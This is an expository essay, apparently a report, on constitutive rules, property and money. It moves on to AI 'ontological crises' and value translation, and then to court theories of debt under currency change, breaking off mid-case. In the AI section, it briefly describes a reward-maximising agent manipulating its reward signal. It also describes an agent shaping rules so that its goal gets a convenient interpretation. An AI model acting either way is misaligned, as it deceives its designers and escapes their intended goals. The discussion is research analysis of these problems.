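The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player uses the land with probability ½. They fight a quarter of the time and leave the land idle another quarter. Each player's average payoff is ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 = 1, which is no better than never using the land.

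The players can do better if whoever arrives first uses the land and the other stays off. The first to arrive gets 2 by using the land and would get 1 by staying off. The other gets 1 by staying off and would get 0 by using it. Neither gains by being the only one to break this pattern. If each is equally likely to arrive first, each player's average payoff is 1.5. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because the players coordinate by responding to a shared signal.

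Hindriks and Guala call the resulting institution property*. The star distinguishes it from real property, which includes more than a right of use. Male speckled wood butterflies behave similarly over patches of sunlight, where the first occupant nearly always drives off an intruder. Hindriks and Guala do not count this as an institution, because the butterflies cannot replace first occupancy with another signal. People can state their strategies as rules and change the signal, for example by giving land to whoever is on a register instead of whoever came first.

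### Splitting the rule in two

Hindriks and Guala summarise the two players' strategies in one regulative rule, R. They then introduce the word "property*" and use it to split R into a base rule, B, and a status rule, S:

- R: Whoever first occupies a piece of land has the right to its exclusive use.
- B: Land that a person was first to occupy is that person's property*.
- S: If land is a person's property*, that person has the right to its exclusive use.

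Money has the same structure. In medieval Finland, the base rule was that squirrel pelts are money, and the status rule was that money is a medium of exchange. Together, the two rules make up a constitutive rule that spells out what "money" means. On this view, constitutive rules are regulative rules with a name, such as "money", added.

Hindriks and Guala use two tests from the logician Nuel Belnap to check that the name adds nothing else. A definition passes the test of eliminability if people can use words they already had to restate everything they say with the new word. It passes the test of conservativeness if it lets them derive nothing new, apart from statements that contain the new word. Hindriks and Guala argue that "property*" passes both. Anyone can recover R by joining B and S at the word they share and then dropping that word, and people who follow B and S behave exactly as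 people who follow R do.

A definition can fail the test of conservativeness. Suppose that first occupiers have only the right to graze animals, and someone defines "property*" as land that a person was first to occupy and may therefore sell. This supposed definition would change the law, because it implies that first occupiers may sell their land, which did not follow before.

The legal philosopher Alf Ross had made a similar argument in "Tû-tû" (1957), which *In defence of constitutive rules* (Roversi, 2021) discusses. In Ross's imaginary tribe, anyone who eats the chief's food becomes "tû-tû", and anyone who is tû-tû must undergo a purification ceremony. Ross argued that the word refers to nothing, since the tribe could require the ceremony of anyone who eats the chief's food. He thought that "ownership" works in the same way, linking facts such as purchase and inheritance to legal consequences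 such as a right to damages. If a legal system had six ways to acquire a thing and eight consequences of owning it, lawyers would need 48 rules to link them directly, but only 14 with the word "ownership" in between. Ross accepted that an account without the word would be too unwieldy to use.

### The missing right

Searle replied that the argument fails at its first step. The players' strategies are instructions to use the land or not to use it, but a landowner is not under orders to do anything. R refers to a right, and the strategies do not contain one, so R cannot be a summary of them. Searle accuses Hindriks and Guala of introducing the right without acknowledging it.

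The payoffs support this objection. If the first occupier leaves the land idle, the other player gets 2 by using it and 1 by staying off, so they have a reason to move in. Real owners can leave a field fallow and still keep others out, but nothing in the game gives the first occupier that power.

Searle also compares promising with driving. Apart from the law, his only reason for driving on the right is that everyone else does. If promises worked the same way, his reason for keeping them would disappear when other people broke theirs. He suspects that most people may break most of their promises, but thinks his own still bind him, so the obligation cannot come from an equilibrium.

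Searle's historical example is less persuasive. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, American settlers could gain 160 acres by building a house on the land and farming it for five years. He argues that this was not an equilibrium, because federal law imposed the scheme and families cheated by claiming adjacent plots. But punishment can give people a reason to follow a rule, and cheating may show only that the punishment was too weak or too rare.

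### Rights as costs

Guala and Hindriks (2015), in *A Unified Social Ontology*, agree that an owner need not use the land. Their property game involves two herding peoples, the Nuer and the Dinka, on either side of a dried-up river. Land can belong to the Nuer even if they never graze cattle on it, as long as they may do so and the Dinka may not. They treat a permission as the absence of a prohibition, and a prohibition as a reduction in payoff, δ (delta), for anyone who violates it.

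Suppose we add this loss to the property game, so that the second person to arrive loses δ whenever they use the land. If the owner leaves it idle, the second person gets 2 − δ by using it and 1 by staying off. If δ is greater than 1, they do better to stay off whatever the owner does. For example, if δ is 1.5, using the land gives them 0.5 when the owner leaves it idle and −1.5 when the owner is there. The owner doesn't lose δ and can use the land or leave it idle.

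The cost δ could represent a fine, other people's resentment or a guilty conscience. In *Understanding institutions*, their reply to critics, Hindriks and Guala (2015) argue that a satisfactory theory of institutions must be compatible with different accounts of why norms bind people. Adding δ answers part of Searle's objection, since the model can now represent an owner who may leave the land idle. But δ measures the strength of a reason without explaining why anyone has it, and a gang that beats up trespassers could produce the same number.

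Smit, Buekens and du Plessis (2011), in *What is Money?*, accept that consequence. They replace "X counts as Y in C" with "S is incentivised to act in manner Z towards X", where S is now a person. A red traffic light, for example, is an object at which drivers have an incentive to stop. In Searle's example, a tribe's boundary wall crumbles into a line of stones, which still keeps outsiders away because people recognise it as a border. Smit and colleagues answer with two castaways who divide an island by each threatening to beat up the other if he crosses a line. They argue that this line is a border too, although the men have formed no joint intention and accepted no status. The border exists whether people respect it because of threats, laws or moral beliefs.

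Smit and colleagues compare words such as "border" to talk of the sun rising, which is useful even though it is the earth that moves. They admit that money is harder to translate. A simple definition would describe it as something people have an incentive to acquire for exchange, but buying and selling are themselves institutional. They expect that a longer analysis could remove those words too. Their later paper, *Developing the incentivized action view of institutional reality* (2014), extends the account to property, promises and companies.

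*Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control* (Hindriks 2021) gives obligation a larger role. On this account, a social norm exists when many people expect others to believe that everyone ought to follow it. Some may also believe this themselves, partly because of what they expect of others, and the belief can motivate them without any threat of punishment. A norm can also exist even if nobody believes in it. In Hindriks's imaginary dictatorship, Oppressia, people express allegiance to the state because they fear punishment. They all secretly condemn this norm, but each thinks the others believe in it.

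In Hindriks's account, people may follow a rule because they think they ought to, which is something close to Searle's reasons for action. But the account still consists of beliefs, expectations and preferences. It describes how people respond to an obligation they believe they have, whereas Searle holds that a promise creates the obligation itself.

### What remains of a wish to own

If Hindriks and Guala are right, a wish to own a field is a wish for certain treatment. Someone with this wish wants to use the field, to have others keep off it even when it is idle, and perhaps to be able to sell it. Suppose they already have all of this, and a stranger offers to also make them the owner for a fee. If the word "owner" adds nothing, the stranger is offering nothing they don't already have. Having all of this and owning the field would be the same outcome, so a utility function could not give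 them different values.

On Searle's view, ownership could still be something to buy beyond other people's obedience. Neighbours might keep off the field only because they fear its occupier, without accepting that the occupier has any right to it. The occupier might want, for its own sake, to be the owner and not merely someone whom everyone obeys. Fear and acceptance could produce the same cost δ, so a description that records only δ would miss this difference.

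However, a longer translation could include it. The occupier could say, "I want my neighbours to believe that they ought to keep off." This sentence mentions an obligation but not property, and Hindriks's account allows for such beliefs. Searle could reply that the occupier wants the neighbours actually to have the obligation, not just to believe in it. But he also holds that a status exists only while people collectively accept it, so on his view the occupier's ownership would end if everyone stopped recognising it. The disagreement therefore affects only someone who wants to have a right in addition to everyone's acceptance of it and the conduct that goes with it.

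Even if a preference cannot be restated without words like "money" and "property", this would not show that people want statuses for their own sake. Ownership may be more than being treated as an owner, and a farmer may still care only about the crop. Searle's theory allows that someone could want ownership for its own sake, as something distinct from that treatment, but it does not establish whether a particular person does.

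### Two ways to remove the word

Even if "property*" can be removed, the two ways of removing it give different preferences. B describes a way for land to become property*, and S describes what follows once it has. Neither is exactly equivalent to the word, so anyone replacing it has to choose one.

They could define property* as land that a person was first to occupy, which makes B true by definition and gives S the same content as R. Or they could define it as land that a person has the exclusive right to use, which makes S true by definition and gives B the same content as R. Each definition passes Belnap's tests when added to R. Hindriks and Guala lean towards the one based on use, since they treat status rules as giving the meaning of status words. If first occupation is the only way to gain exclusive use, both definitions apply to the same land until the rules change.

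Suppose a farmer was the first to occupy ten hectares. In one reform, the community stops basing ownership on first occupation and uses a register instead, which lists only four hectares as the farmer's. In another reform, the ten hectares remain the farmer's property*, but anyone may now graze animals there. For simplicity, assume that the derived reading counts only hectares that the farmer can use exclusively.

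| Rules | Fixed-rule | Rule-in-force | Derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| New base rule: land belongs to whoever is on the register | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| New status rule: anyone may graze on it | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The fixed-rule reading follows today's B, so it still counts the land the farmer reached first. The derived reading follows S, so it counts exclusive use however the farmer gets it. Each reading can therefore be translated without the word "property*".

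The rule-in-force reading covers whatever the word "property*" applies to at the time. It agrees with the derived reading about the register and with the fixed-rule reading about open grazing, so neither "land I reached first" nor "land I can use exclusively" captures it in both cases. The farmer could say that they want as much as possible of whatever the community will then call "property*", but this still mentions the word and makes the preference partly about how people will talk.

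Changes in real institutions can also affect the base rule more than the status rule, or the reverse. Parliament's reform of the law that had given the Grahams their land mainly changed the base rule. The German inflation mainly affected the status rule, because marks still counted as marks but people became less willing to accept them in exchange.

### When an institution survives a change in its rules

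Anyone who adopts the rule-in-force reading must also decide whether what people later call "property" or "money" is still the same institution. Otherwise, a government could satisfy a wish for more money by calling bottle tops "money".

In *Précis of Understanding Institutions*, Guala considers this question through the debate about same-sex marriage. Some traditionalists argued that marriage is necessarily between a man and a woman, so including same-sex couples would turn it into a different institution. Guala replies by distinguishing types of institution from tokens. A token is a particular solution to a coordination problem, such as one country's marriage law at a given time. A type is identified by its function, the kind of problem it solves. Marriage helps people raise children, manage property and support one another. Same-sex unions serve some of these functions, so Guala counts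 them as marriages.

By this test, changing a base rule usually leaves the type intact. The farmer's community still has property after it introduces the register, because the register also determines who may use which land. But if nobody can exclude anyone else under the open grazing reform, the institution no longer determines this, and the ten hectares may be property in name only. Someone who wants property in Guala's sense would then count zero hectares, as on the derived reading. The test does not settle every case, because Guala requires only some of the classic functions and does not say how many an institution can lose and still belong to the type.

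Roversi argues that the purpose of a status also guides changes to its rules. A law student fails an exam and asks his professor for extra help, which could mean one or two weeks of private teaching. The professor says he has already done his duty. "But you are a professor!" the student replies. No existing rule requires the extra teaching, but the reply makes sense because the student is appealing to a professor's role, which he takes to be helping students understand. Roversi concludes that "professor" means more than the current rules. Lawmakers can similarly extend the idea of ownership from physical things to intellectual property without starting afresh.

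A defender of Hindriks and Guala could say that the student is appealing to the purpose of the regulative rules. Roversi answers that the rules' separate purposes do not explain how the rules fit together. The rule for each chess piece helps make the game balanced and challenging, but someone revising the rules also needs to know that the queen is meant to be powerful and the pawns expendable. This is good evidence that people reason with status concepts when they reform institutions. It is weaker evidence that a status is something further to want, since someone could care about the purpose the student mentioned without caring about the title of professor.

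Morin doubts that anyone can identify in advance which rules an institution needs to survive. French jurists once believed the kingdom would collapse without the Salic Law, which barred women from the throne, but the kingdom had existed for centuries before anyone lost the crown because of it. Queens and bishops were early additions to chess, and some people who know this still feel a game without them would not be chess. Many older versions of football are related to the modern game by historical descent rather than by similar rules.

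Names may make people stricter about such changes. In an experiment by Morin, participants read about a woman who teaches her son a recipe for bread with mustard, which he then makes with ketchup instead. They rated from 0 to 9 whether he had truly made her recipe. When the story called it "the recipe", the average ratings were 2.75 if she had invented it and 2.92 if it was typical of her country. When the story called it "the Barratz", the averages were 2.34 and 1.63. The name's effect was statistically significant but modest. This suggests that people may feel a practice is no longer "really" the same partly because it has a name.

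Whether a saver who wants as much money as possible under the rules in force has reason to keep a currency can depend on whether they identify money by its function or its history. During the inflation, some Germans adopted foreign currencies, which were taking over the mark's function as money. A saver who identified money by its function would have had reason to exchange their marks. One who identified it by its history would have had reason to keep them, because the mark was still the German money that savers had put away in 1918.

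## Translating a goal when the model of the world changes

During the German inflation, a saver who had wanted money in 1918 had to decide what now counted as that money. Artificial intelligence researchers have studied a related problem, in which an agent states its goal in terms of one model of the world and then adopts a different model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects that a model contains.

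De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, the new model may not include atoms, and then the agent can no longer calculate how good a state is.

One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. A saver with this kind of goal would be satisfied by any bank statement showing a large figure, even a forged one.

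### De Blanc's method

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends only on the new state. Both the move and the observation may involve chance.

Such a model has a transition matrix Tˣ for each action x and a single output matrix A. Column j of Tˣ gives the probability of each next state when the current state is j, and column j of A gives the probability of each observation in state j. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The two models may have different numbers of states, but they must have the same actions and observations.

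The agent's utilities apply to old states, so it needs a map φ (phi) from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, meaning that it can match one new state with several old states, each with some probability. If φᵢⱼ is the probability that new state j corresponds to old state i, the translated utility of j is

U₁(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ × U₀(i).

De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on the labels of their states. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should be close to an exact match.

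To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second one from old states to new ones. He writes it as φ⁻¹, but it need not be a true inverse, so ψ (psi) is a less misleading name. With both maps, the agent can use either model to imitate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, it can translate its present state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. The matrix ψT₀ˣφ should therefore be close to T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣψ should be close to T₀ˣ. The models should also predict similar observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁ψ to A₀.

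De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the true probability distribution and q an approximation to it, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ).

It is 0 when q equals p. If p makes an event certain and q gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is 1 bit. If q gives probability 0 to something that can happen under p, the divergence is infinite. For two matrices, D is the sum of the divergences between their columns. The method chooses φ and ψ to minimise

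Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ).

The formula above follows the paper's description in words. The paper's printed formula has ψA₀φ and φA₁ψ in place of A₀φ and A₁ψ, but the printed products are generally undefined, because A₀ and A₁ produce observations while ψ and φ take states as input.

### The longer corridor

De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. The agent can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utilities for the four squares are (0, 0, 0, 1). It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

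A simple program looked for the best maps by starting from random values and making small improvements. It sometimes got stuck at maps that were not the best available but that no small change would improve. The best result from ten runs gave this φ:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
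| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two ends match exactly, and the new middle square is split almost evenly between the two old inner squares. The goal of standing at the right end becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), which de Blanc considered the most plausible answer.

The match is worse in the middle of the corridor. An agent that moves right from new square 3 is certain to reach new square 4. Translated into the old model, the agent starts on old square 2 or 3 with about equal probability and moves to old square 3 or 4. The published return map sends old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715, and old square 4 to the new right end. The old model therefore gives new square 4 a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 ≈ 0.36, a divergence of about 1.5 bits.

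This matters if the agent's goal was to stand on the third square. Its old utilities were then (0, 0, 1, 0), and φ turns them into (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so the agent will head for square 4. In the old corridor, the third square from the left was also the square next to the right end, but in the new one these are different squares. The method assigns a higher utility to the square next to the end, which is the wrong square if the designer meant the third from the left.

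The 0.496 is also hard to interpret. It was originally the probability that new square 3 corresponds to old square 3, but in the translated goal it is a degree of success. The agent would therefore prefer standing on square 3 for certain to a 45% chance of square 4 with square 1 otherwise. Yet under either meaning of the goal, one of squares 3 and 4 is worth 1 and the other 0, so square 3 is never half as good as square 4. The entry *Ontology identification problem* on the online reference site Arbital recommends that an AI system in this position ask its programmers what they meant instead of pursuing a weighted mixture.

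### Translating a currency

The corridor can also represent a bank account, though De Blanc does not discuss money. Suppose an account can hold 0, 100, 200 or 300 crowns. Working adds 100 crowns up to the limit, and buying a basket of goods removes 100. The bank tells the holder only whether the account is empty, full or neither. If working corresponds to moving right and buying to moving left, the matrices are the same as for the four-square corridor.

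If the government multiplies all balances, wages and prices by ten, the states become 0, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, and the matrices stay the same. The best φ matches 1,000 new crowns with 100 old ones, and so on, with a total divergence of zero. A goal of having 300 crowns becomes a goal of having 3,000. Because the method ignores the labels on the states, it supplies the conversion that an agent on the fixed-rule reading needs. An agent on the rule-in-force reading does not need the translation, since it accepts the new figure as it stands.

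Bulgaria's change to the euro almost fits this pattern. A euro cent is worth nearly two stotinki (hundredths of a lev), so two balances that differed by one stotinka, which few savers would care about, could become the same balance in euros. The new model has about half as many states as the old one, and φ would spread each euro balance over about two neighbouring lev balances.

A goal stated in a withdrawn currency is harder to translate. Suppose the holder keeps crowns in a drawer and observes only whether a shop will sell the holder a basket. The government then withdraws the crown without replacing it, and shops always refuse. Under the old model, a holder with 300 crowns was certain to get a basket. No state in the new model leads to a sale, so A₁ψ gives a sale probability 0 whatever ψ is. The last term of the formula is then infinite for every pair of maps, so the method cannot choose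 among them.

A small chance of error in the observations would make the total finite but large. The method would then choose the least bad match, probably treating a drawer of dead notes as an empty one, because shops refuse the holder in both cases. It could not show that the goal no longer applies, because each column of φ must add up to 1, so every new state must be matched with some old state. If the holder instead observed the number of notes in the drawer, the observation terms would favour matching 300 dead notes with 300 good ones. As with the 200 abandoned notes of option D, the answer depends on whether money is described in terms of paper or acceptance.

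Suppose instead that the country splits into a northern and a southern state. Each issues its own crown, wages and prices stay the same, and nothing the holder observes shows which crown they have. A straightforward translation matches 300 crowns of either kind with 300 old crowns, so the two kinds get the same utility. Nothing in the model's structure could favour the northern crown, because swapping "north" and "south" throughout the new model would leave every matrix unchanged. Equal utility suits a saver who identifies money by its function, but one who identifies it by its history may want only the crown whose issuer took over from the old central bank. The matrices do not show which issuer that was.

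### When the world changes instead

De Blanc expects the two models to resemble each other because both describe the same reality. In the original example, the corridor had five squares all along and the agent was mistaken. But when a currency is redenominated, a saver's old model may have been correct before the reform and their new one correct after it, so the two need not be similar.

Suppose instead that the corridor really did have four squares, and a builder then adds a fifth. The old and new matrices are the same as de Blanc's, so the goal of standing on the third square again becomes (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), but now the old third square still exists. If the builder added the new square at the left end, the old third square is now the fourth, and the translation happens to be right. If the builder added it at the right end, the old third square is still the third, and the translation sends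 the agent to the wrong place. The matrices are the same in both cases because they do not include the building work.

For currencies, the law often supplies this missing history. Bulgaria's official conversion rate determined which euro balance continued each lev balance, so nobody had to infer it by comparing two economies. When the law is less clear, courts may have to decide how much is owed in the new currency on an old debt.

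An agent that knows the rules can change may also avoid the crisis. It can use a single model whose states are pairs (r, b) of rules and base facts, and a reform then changes the state without making the model wrong. De Blanc ends by suggesting that a designer could specify one model, give utilities for only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. This suggestion fits the case better than the map φ does. A saver who has only thought about balances under today's rules also has preferences over only some of the states. The fixed-rule, rule-in-force and derived readings can give the same preferences over all of those balances and still extend them to other rules in different ways.

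The agent may also have helped to cause the change. The clubs of the English Football League voted for the rule that reordered their table, whereas discovering that atoms have nuclei does not change the atoms. If an agent can influence the rules it will use to translate its goal, it has a reason to prefer rules that make the translated goal easier to satisfy. Arbital raises this danger for AI systems and lists research goals that address it. One is to show that an agent would have no motive to shape the world so that its goal gets a convenient interpretation. Another is for the agent to treat the boundaries of its categories as a historical fact that its future choices cannot influence.

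The fixed-rule reading satisfies that second condition because today's rules will be a historical fact tomorrow. The rule-in-force reading cannot, because if a club wants to finish high under whatever rule the league adopts, what counts as "high" depends on a future vote in which the club itself takes part.

### Whether to keep the old value

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) applies de Blanc's idea to people. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects such as coins, and its utility function takes those objects as input. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function no longer receives the kind of input it was designed for, and the robot crashes.

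A change in the rules would cause a different failure. If the government withdrew the coins, the robot's model would still contain round metal discs of the right size and colour. The robot would keep collecting them, with no sign that anything was wrong.

Dai suggests that people are in some ways like the robot. In everyday thinking, pain is a simple property of a person, whereas physics describes only particles. People mostly keep their everyday model and use physics when it helps with a particular prediction, so they never have to say which movements of particles amount to pain. Dai doubts that this will keep working if minds can one day be copied or merged, and thinks there may be no principled translation.

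The site's *Rescuing the utility function* is more optimistic. It describes people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that warmth does not exist and stop caring about it, or that it exists and is made of moving particles, and value it as before. The entry recommends the second response as a default, meaning that if X turns out to be composed of Y, people should feel about Y as they felt about X.

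The entry concedes that consistency alone does not require this. Someone who has stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as someone who now values the motion of particles, and neither has a reason to adopt the other's values. The argument appeals to people who have not yet decided, and it assumes that ending up with no values would be an odd way to resolve their confusion. Dai questions whether people should be confident that their values will survive so neatly. The warmth example supports that confidence only to a limited extent, because heat corresponds closely to a single physical quantity and many other things people value may not.

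The default does apply to the worry that nobody really owns anything, which someone might have if Hindriks and Guala persuade them that "property" is only a name linking certain facts to certain conduct. On the rescue view, that person has just learned what owning consists of, and can value ownership as much as before.

Some beliefs about value, however, rest on factual mistakes. People once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, and someone might have decided that this fluid was what made warmth good. The entry suggests that, on learning that caloric does not exist, they go back to the feeling they had before they adopted the theory and work out again what it applies to, rather than look for the nearest substitute, perhaps electricity. Similarly, someone who learns that today's banknotes are not claims on gold can ask why they wanted banknotes in the first place, rather than look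 for the currency most like a gold receipt. This will often lead them to the derived reading.

The entry also discusses Alice, who believes that ownership should pass only by consent. She then realises that property is made of atoms, and that her own body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She could abandon the idea of ownership, return to her first feelings about deserving and owning, or keep her theory and accept that a person can own a changing collection of atoms. Because no factual error led her to the theory, the entry does not assume that she should return to those first feelings. Many people affected by a change of rule are in a similar position. Before English land law was reformed, owners were right to believe that they could lose their land if someone else occupied it for twelve years, so they had no mistake to correct after the reform.

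### When one concept becomes several

Translation is harder when an old concept corresponds to more than one thing in the new model. *Rescuing the utility function* gives the example of people who valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as one kind of warmth. After learning that the two have different causes, they may value both, or decide they had only ever cared about one.

*Ontology identification problem* describes an AI system built to make as much diamond as possible. Its designers know about atoms but not nuclei, so they treat carbon as a basic type of object and define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bound to four other carbon atoms. If the system can consider only universes made of such atoms, it will respond to evidence of quantum physics by concluding that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics. It will keep its definition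 of carbon and try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation.

Suppose instead that the system can accept the new physics and redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons. It must then decide whether carbon-14 should count, since it forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The old definition did not cover this case because the people who wrote it did not know about neutrons. Experiments could not settle the question, even if they revealed everything else about carbon-14. The entry compares the choice to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities of people but not others.

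Stuart Armstrong calls the general phenomenon model splintering. A word works well in one model because several features always occur together, but those features separate in a finer or wider model. Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* uses examples from physics, such as the move from the ideal gas laws to more detailed accounts of gases, and also describes a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. This person could then be loyal to Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia without often having to choose between them. After Yugoslavia broke up, they had to decide which loyalty mattered most.

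The Yugoslav example is closer to a change of rule than the examples from physics are, because the country existed and then ceased to exist. The farmer with ten hectares faced a smaller version of the same problem. The farmer's choices before the reforms could not show whether they cared about reaching the land first or having exclusive use of it, because the two had always occurred together.

### What a goal refers to

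Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that the difficulty begins before anyone changes their model. People value things that they infer and do not directly observe, such as the happiness of strangers. Statistical models call these latent variables. People want the strangers to be happy, and would not be satisfied with a false belief that they are. But latent variables belong to a model, and some may correspond to nothing in the world, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts.

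An AI system trying to help such a person may make bad predictions if it uses the person's model, but its own model may not include the things the person values. Wentworth's problem is to say which things in the world, if any, a person's latent variables refer to, and what "refer" means here.

General acceptance is a large part of what makes a note money, whereas ghosts would not come to exist even if everyone believed in them. A person's idea of money can therefore refer to something real because other people's models of the world include money too, and it can stop doing so when those people change their minds.

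A later result gives conditions under which translation must succeed. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models give the same probabilities to two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with their own latent variable. Once that variable is known, X₁ must give no further information about X₂, a condition Wentworth and Lorell call mediation. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses.

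Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers exactly when hers also satisfies redundancy, meaning that it can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. An example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, which someone can estimate accurately from either of two separate portions of the gas. The proof uses the fact that Bob's variable must account for all the information X₁ and X₂ share. Alice's variable can be worked out from either one, so it is part of that shared information, and Bob's variable must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so Alice has no guarantee unless each of them determines hers.

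The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows whether the first was mostly heads, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The coin's bias therefore determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

The theorem can also apply to a price level, such as the number of crowns a basket of goods costs. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the price tags in two halves of a large market. Either half is enough to estimate the price level roughly, and once the price level is known, the tags in one half add little information about the other. Now suppose an economist with a quite different theory of money predicts the tags equally well and fully explains the connection between the two halves. That theory would need variables that nearly determine the price level.

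"Owner" may be a natural latent if the land register and the way people treat a field each reveal the same owner, but sometimes they don't. In 1997 Pye was still the registered proprietor of the Berkshire land, while the Grahams were farming it. Redundancy still holds approximately if such cases are rare, but if they are common, the two sources no longer reveal a single owner, and the theorem does not guarantee that another agent's model will contain anything equivalent to "owner".

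The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, which limits what it can show about reforms. That assumption suits two scientists with rival accounts of the same world. A saver's models from before and after a redenomination predict different price tags, so the theorem does not connect them. It could connect two models that both cover the whole period, including the reform, but the saver would still have to decide whether they cared about the number of currency units they held or what those units could buy.

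Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, extends this approach to models with many latent variables, each of which helps to explain a particular group of observations. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains how such models are scored. For any group of observations, the score compares the total information in all the latent variables that contribute to the group with the information in the observations. In a perfect model, the first amount never exceeds the second. If two perfect models describe the same observations, each concept in one determines its counterpart in the other, where a concept is a latent variable together with the broader variables above it. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result.

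Perfect models are rare because a single observation must be enough to work out every latent variable that contributes to it. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes weaker conditions. If the variables in both models are sufficiently separate, they still match one to one. Without that separation, a small set of variables in one model determines each variable in the other. Eisenstat considers the main worked example, in which each observation is a sum of rolls of biased dice, somewhat artificial, and says it is not yet well understood which cases such theorems cover.

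Matching one variable to several could still help an agent translate a goal. If a new model replaced "owner" with separate variables for who may use a field, sell it and exclude others from it, the agent could recover the old variable as long as one person held all three rights. If a reform gave these rights to different people, the agent would again have to decide which rights it had wanted.

Other recent work avoids translation by letting the agent learn the value of new situations directly. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025), an agent that meets states it did not know existed gives each one a neutral starting value, then learns from the rewards it receives. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an agent revises its beliefs about what causes what, but utility is one of the variables in its model, and the paper suggests it is reasonable to assume that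 the agent can always observe its utility. A saver who learned this way would find out what euros were worth to them by using them. That would suit someone who wants money for what it buys, but it would not help them decide beforehand how to vote on the currency.

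## How courts decide what an old debt means in new money

If the pound has changed since the parties made a contract for 100 pounds, a judge hearing the claim must decide how much of the new money the debtor owes. A saver can learn what the new currency is worth by spending it, but the judge has to name a sum. That sum depends on what the debtor owes rather than what the creditor wants, but it also depends on what "100 pounds" refers to.

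Suppose a borrower owes 100 coins, which would buy 100 baskets of goods. Before the debt falls due, the government halves the silver in each coin and prices rise by 60%. There are three main theories of what the borrower now owes:

- **Metallism:** the same weight of metal, which takes 200 new coins.
- **Nominalism:** the same number of units, which is 100 new coins.
- **Revalorisation**, or valorism: the same purchasing power, which takes 160 new coins.

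| Theory | New coins owed | Silver, measured in old coins | Baskets the creditor can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metallism | 200 | 100 | 125 |
| Nominalism | 100 | 50 | 62.5 |
| Revalorisation | 160 | 80 | 100 |

The creditor loses 37.5 baskets under nominalism. Metallism leaves the creditor with 25 extra baskets, because each coin has lost half its silver but prices have not doubled.

Metallism resembles the fixed-rule reading if the old rules defined a coin by its silver. Nominalism resembles the rule-in-force reading because, under it, a pound is whatever counts as a pound on the day of payment. Revalorisation resembles the derived reading. The lawyers who developed these theories were not discussing preferences, so these comparisons are this report's own.

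Under nominalism, a debtor owes a fixed number of units of value, which need not be coins. Medieval coins usually had no number on them, and the ruler proclaimed how many made a pound. In an example from the blog Moneyness (2016), a debtor owes 2.5 pounds and can pay with 75 coins called testoons, because 30 testoons make a pound. If the monarch raises that number to 40, the debtor still owes 2.5 pounds but needs 100 testoons to pay it.

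### The Case of Mixed Money

The leading English case on nominalism, *Gilbert v Brett*, arose from a debasement in Ireland. Bagwell's *Ireland under the Stuarts and During the Interregnum* relates that Brett, a Drogheda merchant, bought goods from Gilbert of London in April 1601. Brett promised to pay £100 in "sterling current and lawful money of England" at Christ Church, Dublin. In May, before payment was due, Queen Elizabeth I issued new Irish coins that were only a quarter silver. Commonplace's *Money Talks* explains that she used them to pay her army in Ireland and kept the difference between their face value and the value of their metal.

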